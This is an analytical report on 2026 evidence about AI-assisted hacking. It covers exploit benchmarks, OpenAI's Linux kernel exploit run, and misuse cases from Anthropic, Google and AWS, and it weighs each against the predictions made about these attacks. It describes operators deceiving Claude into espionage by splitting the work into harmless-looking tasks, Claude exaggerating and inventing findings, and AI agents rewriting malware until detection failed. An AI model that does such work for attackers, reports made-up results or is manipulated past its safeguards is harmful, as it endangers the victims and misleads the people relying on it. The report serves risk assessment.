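The average attack score, on a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit, ranged from 0.19 in the hardest environment to 0.60 in the easiest. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 across the environments, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 0.59. If that result holds on more tasks, attackers may not need access to a restricted model for this kind of work.

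On 209 publicly disclosed flaws, the same study found success rates of 77 to 96 per cent for three older systems. The models may have done much better because they could remember answers, but the two sets also differed in difficulty, systems tested and scoring, and the researchers state that they cannot separate these causes. On the public flaws, an attack counted if it reproduced the observable signs of the flaw, and the systems received diagnostic information about the crash, which made the test much less demanding than fetching a flag. Opus 4.7 passed it for 167 of the 209 flaws but exploited only seven of the 898 in ExploitGym.

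The study therefore shows that AI systems can attack flaws whose solutions they could not have looked up, but it doesn't measure how much memory inflates other scores. OpenAI's Linux run is stronger evidence against the memory explanation. Nobody could have published an exploit for a flaw that nobody had reported, and at least 545 of the 948 flaws were still not public when the run ended. The model may well have learned general techniques from published exploits, as human researchers do.

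### Did the tests predict what followed?

In May, GPT-5.5 exploited 11 per cent of ExploitGym's kernel flaws with standard defences off. In October, a newer OpenAI model exploited 948 kernel flaws even though standard defences were on. Anyone who used the May score to predict the rest of the year would have badly underestimated how well AI could exploit kernel flaws by October.

The newer model explains part of the difference. The October agents could also choose among 1,724 reproduced flaws, while ExploitGym assigns one flaw per task and gives no credit for using another. Attackers can usually choose too, because any flaw that gives control will do. And OpenAI spent over a million dollars, compared with about $31,000 for GPT-5.5's whole ExploitGym run (calculated from the average cost per task).

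Tests of a model working alone can also understate what a skilled person achieves with it. In Anthropic's internal tests, Opus 4.6 had a success rate close to zero at writing exploits by itself, yet the outside company used it to exploit the FreeBSD flaw.

But ExploitGym scores are too high for judging whether a model can exploit one particular flaw on a protected machine, because the test switches the defences off and guarantees an input that triggers the flaw.

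### What a local exploit doesn't do

An attacker can't use a local escalation exploit until he can run programs on the machine. He might get that access by stealing a password, deceiving an employee or exploiting a second flaw over the network. OpenAI's run started from an ordinary account, so it skipped this step.

Local exploits are most dangerous where many people share a machine, as in universities and much of the cloud. Copy Fail, a Linux flaw disclosed in 2026, lets an attacker break out of the containers that separate programs on a server and compromise machines that serve several customers. Techzine reports that attackers have exploited recent Linux flaws of this kind, though it doesn't attribute those attacks to AI. OpenAI now advises treating an ordinary account on an unpatched system as "functionally equivalent to root access for a well-resourced threat actor". It also recommends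 extra isolation around programs, so that an attacker who takes over one part of a system can't reach the rest.

There is much less evidence for remote exploits. Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence. The model succeeded on FreeBSD, where some of those layers were missing. OpenAI's October model might do better than Mythos Preview did in April, but the published Linux results cover only local attacks.

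These experiments also had no defenders, and neither news account of the Linux run reports how reliably the exploits work. The July break-in at Hugging Face is more informative about attacks on real organisations, because OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to get past network restrictions and compromise servers.

The second prediction, that AI would turn serious unknown flaws into working exploits, has come true for local attacks on Linux. The main evidence is a company's report on its own unreleased model, but only a very large error could account for the hundreds of exploits that OpenAI's staff reviewed one by one. For remote attacks, the evidence is one well-documented case in FreeBSD and some browser exploits whose details Anthropic withheld.

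The Linux run regularly succeeded at finding and exploiting zero-days, which suggests OC3 on RAND's scale. The hundreds of unpublished exploits resemble the access to "zero-days at scale" that RAND's experts considered likely only from OC4 upwards. But they all affect one operating system and require a foothold, whereas an attacker at that level would also need exploits for any systems between the internet and the first machine. An OC3 operation could afford this kind of search if it could get the model and build the pipeline. The search of Google's hardened kernel cost about $33,000, which is a small part of OC3's $1 million budget but more than OC2's $10,000.

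## Have attackers using AI performed above their former level?

Most of the results so far came from specialists at AI developers and security companies who had no wish to harm anyone. But two of the four predictions are about attackers: that AI would complete intrusions into defended organisations, and that it would let unskilled people do what used to take skilled groups.

Showing that AI raised an attacker's level requires knowing what the attacker could do without it. RAND's trial had a control group for this purpose, but investigators of a real attack don't. They see what the attacker did with AI, and sometimes what he asked a model to do, and have to judge from experience how far he would have got without it.

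### A beginner's six hours

Otto (2026) is a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop and has no coding experience. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, he describes how he found, tested and reported a flaw in six hours with two free language models.

One of the models, Gemini Flash 3.8, suggested looking at plugins for WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, and in particular at plugins that handle files. Otto chose WPIDE, which lets a site's administrators edit and run code and has more than 40,000 active installations. Following the AI's instructions, he installed the plugin, opened its folder in a code editor and searched for a label whose meaning he didn't know.

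He eventually reported a cross-site request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to the site. Patchstack, a WordPress security company, validated the report 24 hours later, and the flaw received a CVE number.

Otto made some useful choices himself, avoiding both abandoned software, where a flaw would matter to nobody, and heavily studied software such as Linux. Unlike most beginners, he also knew the security industry from his job.

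WordPress plugins were also a favourable place to look for flaws. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes an automated search of these plugins in which the main bottleneck was human checking, which took 30 to 60 minutes per flaw. Many others search WordPress software with AI. According to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports to its bug bounty whose senders said they had used AI rose from 16 to about 66 per cent within a few months.

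The case shows that a beginner can find a real flaw with AI, but not how often beginners succeed. Otto would have had much less to report if he had found nothing in six hours, and nobody counts the beginners who gave up. Even if he had promised to publish whatever happened, one success in one attempt would be compatible with any success rate from 2.5 to 100 per cent (exact 95 per cent confidence interval). He also only found the flaw; to use it, an attacker would still have had to trick an administrator.

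### More than 600 firewalls

Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills, apparently after money, who broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. FortiGate devices are firewalls that companies also use to let staff connect from outside.

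The attacker scanned the internet for devices whose management page anyone could reach, then got in by trying commonly reused passwords, not by exploiting a flaw. He downloaded the devices' settings, which contained more passwords and a description of the network behind each device. He used the stolen passwords to enter some of those networks and mapped them with a tool that AI had largely written. In several organisations he took over Active Directory, the system that manages Windows accounts, and copied the complete password database. He also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before they deploy ransomware, although AWS does not report that any ransomware followed.

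He used at least two commercial AI services, one to write his tools and attack plans and the other for help when he got stuck inside a network. He once gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach the remaining machines.

He mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. In his notes, he recorded patched services, closed ports and flaws that didn't apply to the victim's version of the software. AWS found that he could not compile custom exploits, work out why an attack had failed or improvise when the plan didn't fit. When a target was well protected, he moved on to an easier one.

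The evidence is unusually good, because the attacker left his plans, code and victims' details on a publicly accessible server. AWS concludes that the campaign would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the work inside so many different networks, but less convincing for the first step, because criminals had automated scanning and password guessing long before language models. AWS also doesn't say how many devices the attacker tried, so his success rate is unknown.

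### A hacktivist and two students

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who went further with the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news outlets and think tanks. For a month he ran his campaign on stolen API keys, the codes that give paying customers access to an AI service.

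The activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress's reinstallation process, which let him create an administrator account without a valid password. He developed and debugged the exploit with Claude in a single session, tried it on a practice copy and used it successfully against at least four websites. He took about 140,000 records from another target, and some of them included people's political opinions.

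This is strong evidence that AI helped one person use a previously unknown flaw in real attacks. Anthropic presents the case as AI turning a low-level activist into the equivalent of an advanced hacking group, but it doesn't document what he could do beforehand or establish whether he or the model first noticed the WordPress flaw.

The same problem arises with a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, but they had more relevant background than that suggests. They studied at a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

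The group had Claude search for flaws around the clock. Its system loaded a network device's software into a program that converts machine code into a readable form, looked for possible flaws, wrote an exploit and tested it against a copy of the device in the group's lab. If the exploit failed, the system revised it and tried again. One search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic describes attempts to exploit the same kinds of devices at several government organisations, but doesn't say that any of the new flaws let the group in. In the manual break-ins it describes, weak or stolen passwords played a large part.

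CyberScoop's headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026), goes beyond the evidence. The activist and the students ran broad campaigns with few people, but neither case shows them matching states' hardest operations. Anthropic cautions that it chose its most notable cases and that they aren't typical.

Anthropic (2026) separately reviewed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse. It concluded that the difference between high-risk and low-risk users was now orchestration (roughly, the ability to organise AI systems into a working operation) rather than technical skill. If that is right, some people who can't write an exploit may still be dangerous, but they need to be able to orchestrate AI systems, which not every amateur can do.

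### The zero-day that criminals built with AI

On 11 May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), well-known criminals had joined forces to attack many victims at once. Their exploit, a Python script, got around two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page.

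Google's analysts had "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. They pointed to the script's long explanatory comments, detailed help menus, textbook formatting and made-up severity score. They didn't think the criminals had used Google's own Gemini.

These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. The type of flaw does make AI discovery plausible. The tool's developer had written an exception that trusted certain requests, which contradicted the rule that every login needs a second check. A fuzzer would probably miss such a mistake, but a language model can detect that one part of the code contradicts another.

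The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. Criminals can buy or steal those, but a mass attack would have needed many of them. Errors in the criminals' implementation probably also interfered with its use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google told the tool's maintainers about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the campaign before it began.

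So the case shows that experienced criminals got a zero-day with AI's help, but not that they used it in a successful attack. It also doesn't show that they had risen above their former level, since financially motivated groups were already using zero-days in 2025.

### Criminals and spies who leave most of the work to AI

Other criminals had more success without using new flaws. Anthropic describes several people it suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and demands payment not to publish it. Most of their intrusions began with stolen passwords or access codes. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for codes that developers had left inside. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours. A third intrusion went from one stolen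 developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

ShinyHunters had carried out large data thefts before, so these cases mainly show experienced criminals working faster and against more victims. SaferAI's risk models predicted this kind of effect.

The best-known state-linked case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and believes was run by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

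Human operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for a security company doing authorised tests. Claude then mapped a target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and reported back. In the example Anthropic gives, this took Claude one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. After the break-in, Claude tested stolen passwords, moved to other machines and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. The operators approved the use of passwords and decided which data to take.

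Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It bases this on the volume and pace of requests, which reached several per second, too fast for a person, but it doesn't explain how it calculated the percentage. The estimate also doesn't measure how much of the skill came from Claude. The remaining 10 to 20 per cent of the work included choosing targets and making the main decisions, and somebody had to build the system that split the attack into harmless-looking tasks.

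Claude also made the attackers' job harder because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its findings, much as maintainers do with AI-written bug reports.

Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned the company's account when it appeared. The account included no victims' names and no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders can use to look for the same attacker. As a result, nobody else could verify how many intrusions had succeeded or how much Claude had done. Anthropic did publish such traces for several of the cases in its September 2026 report.

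Even if Anthropic's account is entirely accurate, GTG-1002 used mostly ordinary open-source tools, and a state-sponsored group could presumably have broken into the same places without AI, though it would have needed more people. The group succeeded against a handful of its 30 targets, which is a modest rate for a state group, although Anthropic may have stopped some attempts by banning the attackers' accounts over a ten-day period.

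A Russian espionage group used an AI system that may be more worrying for defenders. Anthropic's evidence on the group is consistent with public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a well-known state-linked group. The system's agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote and rebuilt it until it went undetected. They then prepared it for use. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, so this is rare evidence about AI helping attackers respond to defences. But these defences were automatic, and the attackers were already among the most capable in the world.

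North Korean hackers seem to use AI mainly to work on flaws that are already public. Google observed one group, APT45, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check proofs of concept, a task that would be impractical by hand.

### When attackers use flaws that researchers found with AI

Attackers don't need to run a capable model themselves if researchers use one and publish the results. This has happened with Copy Fail, the Linux container flaw, which researchers found with the help of AI. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) lists nine Linux flaws from 2026 that give an ordinary user full control, and a July version marks Copy Fail and one other as actively exploited. Proof-of-concept code was public for all nine, so publishing it evidently doesn't guarantee attacks.

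An AI agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software, which companies use to manage their machines. One group exploited the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more did so within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The attackers stole data and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency, among other things.

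In July, Adam Kues of Searchlight Cyber had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra search the code of WordPress itself. CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks* reports that he adapted a prompt written for hard mathematical problems and told the model not to look for clues in change logs. The model found two flaws that together let a stranger take over a website. Kues says no researcher could have completed the exploit in ten hours without AI. Patchstack soon reported attacks, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* notes that it was unclear exactly what Patchstack had seen.

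The most dramatic case began in October with PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. When PHP runs out of memory, it jumps straight to its clean-up code, even if it is in the middle of building a piece of data. The clean-up code then treats the half-built data as complete, and an attacker who has carefully arranged the leftover data can make PHP run the attacker's own code. The maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years but had not considered it urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

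In early August, researchers at the firm Calif used AI and human expertise to turn this weakness into working exploits. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently with AI tools. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reports by WIRED and the Guardian, quotes a Wiz researcher as saying that no attacker could have used the bug before, "at least, not a human one." AI may therefore have supplied the exploit that people had thought too difficult. But a Calif researcher warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

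PHP's developers planned to release a fix for critical flaws on 22 October but brought it forward by a day after the details leaked on the 20th, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*. Cloudflare recorded tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes after disclosure and millions by the next day. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution.

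Millions of attempts produced very few confirmed successes. As of 23 October, security firms had confirmed none, although 34.4 million PHP installations were still vulnerable, according to the Czech news site Root.cz (*Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*). A few days later the researcher Adel Karimi showed that attackers had run code on his honeypots, and another expert, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed the finding (Root.cz, *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*). These decoys gave the attackers favourable conditions. To take over an ordinary server, an attacker must know its exact version and build of PHP.

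No breach of a real organisation was publicly known at that point. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln cautioned in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that such breaches often become known only weeks or months later.

The PHP case strengthens the evidence on remote exploits, which otherwise consisted mainly of one FreeBSD flaw and some undisclosed browser attacks. Several independent teams built exploits for the PHP flaws, and outsiders saw one work. But the case doesn't establish that attackers used AI. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Amazon detected attempts to exploit the flaws about four days before disclosure and doesn't know how those attackers had learned of them. They might have found the flaws with AI, as three groups of researchers had. Someone might also have told them, since many companies were already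 preparing defences. Or their AI agents might have turned public clues about the unannounced flaws into an exploit, a method that the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy describes in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

Attackers don't seem to favour AI-found flaws in general. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI and could confirm attacks on only 14 of them (1.3 per cent) in the first half of 2026. That was about the rate for all flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026).

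### How many zero-days did attackers use in 2026?

Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, but they can count the zero-days that attackers exploit. If AI had enabled many more people to find zero-days, that count should have risen. Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* (2026).

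Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) extends the count to August 2026. The first three rows below contain its figures, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) and by Help Net Security, and the last two contain VulnCheck's figures.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
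| Exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 (January to August) |
| Exploited zero-days per month | 8 | 11 (January to August) |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high risk | 28 in 12 months | 75 in 8 months |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days | 80 days (January to June) |
| Share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication | 28.9% | 23.4% (January to June) |

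The rise in zero-days is almost 40 per cent, although Infosecurity Magazine calls it marginal. If the rate of 11 a month continued, the year's total would be about 130, well above the record of 100. Much of the increase came in August, when attackers used 22. Without that month, the average would be roughly nine. Google cautions that a single campaign, or a vendor's schedule for publishing flaws, can change the monthly numbers a lot, so one high month is not enough to establish a trend.

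Attacks on already published flaws (n-days) grew faster. If the monthly totals include zero-days, subtracting them leaves about three exploited n-days a month in 2025 and about seven in 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a patch with the old code and work out what it fixed, but they say this is unproven. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes their view that "a flood of new zero-days" did not cause the rise.

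VulnCheck's figures are less alarming. Its shorter median time suggests that attackers are getting faster, but the number of flaws they exploited within a month of publication held steady at around 200 per half-year, while the number of published flaws grew quickly. More public exploit code also doesn't mean more capable attackers. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) found that fake AI-written exploits had become common and that many supposed exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub contained no exploit code.

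### How much AI use goes unseen?

The known cases are a poor sample of attacks that use AI. AWS could describe the FortiGate campaign in detail because the attacker left his files in the open, and Google recognised its zero-day case from comments that a more careful criminal would have deleted. Anthropic can see how people use Claude but not how they use other companies' models. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machine leaves no records with any AI company. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told SiliconANGLE that for every zero-day his team can trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there."

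Investigators can also mistake who is behind an attack. Anthropic argues that a sophisticated operation is no longer reliable evidence of a state attacker. If so, less skilled people using AI may have carried out some of the attacks that investigators blame on experienced groups.

Even the total number of exploited flaws depends on who is counting. VulnCheck recorded nearly 500 in six months, while Google recorded 141 in eight months. Both counts include only attacks that someone noticed, and the most capable states try hardest to keep their zero-days secret.

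In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggests that zero-day attacks have grown so little either because AI isn't yet good enough to find important zero-days in large numbers, or because attackers are finding them and keeping them hidden. He considers the second less likely because so many defenders are searching with AI too.

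His first explanation fits badly with the flaws that AI has found in Linux and curl. A third explanation is that attackers have little need for zero-days. The FortiGate attacker got into more than 600 devices through weak passwords, and ShinyHunters' members mostly used stolen credentials. Attackers who can make money that way have no reason to spend a month searching for an unknown flaw.

Another reason is probably that few attackers seem to have had the models that scored highest in tests. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on its Mythos-class models, and all the attackers in its September report used less capable ones. Google's count also stops in August, before OpenAI's Linux search and the release of GPT-6 Astra. The modest rise in zero-days is therefore fairly good evidence that AI had not enabled large numbers of attackers to find zero-days by the summer of 2026, but much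 weaker evidence about what attackers could do with the highest-scoring models.

### Intrusions and unskilled attackers

The prediction that AI would complete intrusions into defended organisations has partly come true. AI systems did most of the technical work in successful break-ins by GTG-1002 and by ShinyHunters' suspected members, and some developers' own agents also entered real organisations during tests in 2026. The victims were companies and government bodies, so most presumably had some defences, but the published accounts rarely describe them. People also usually chose the targets and made the important decisions. No public case shows an attacker's AI system completing an intrusion against an alert security team without that human help.

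The prediction about unskilled people has weaker support. The FortiGate attacker is the best case for it, because AWS examined his files and judged his skills to be low to medium. AI let him attack far more organisations than he could probably have managed alone, but it didn't get him into well-protected ones. The activist who exploited a previously unknown WordPress flaw did something harder, and his would be the stronger case if he was a novice before, but nobody has published evidence that he was. Otto was certainly a beginner, but he found one flaw and attacked nobody. AI has thus let some low-skilled attackers reach as many targets as a larger group could, but no documented case shows that it has enabled them to defeat good defences as a skilled group could.
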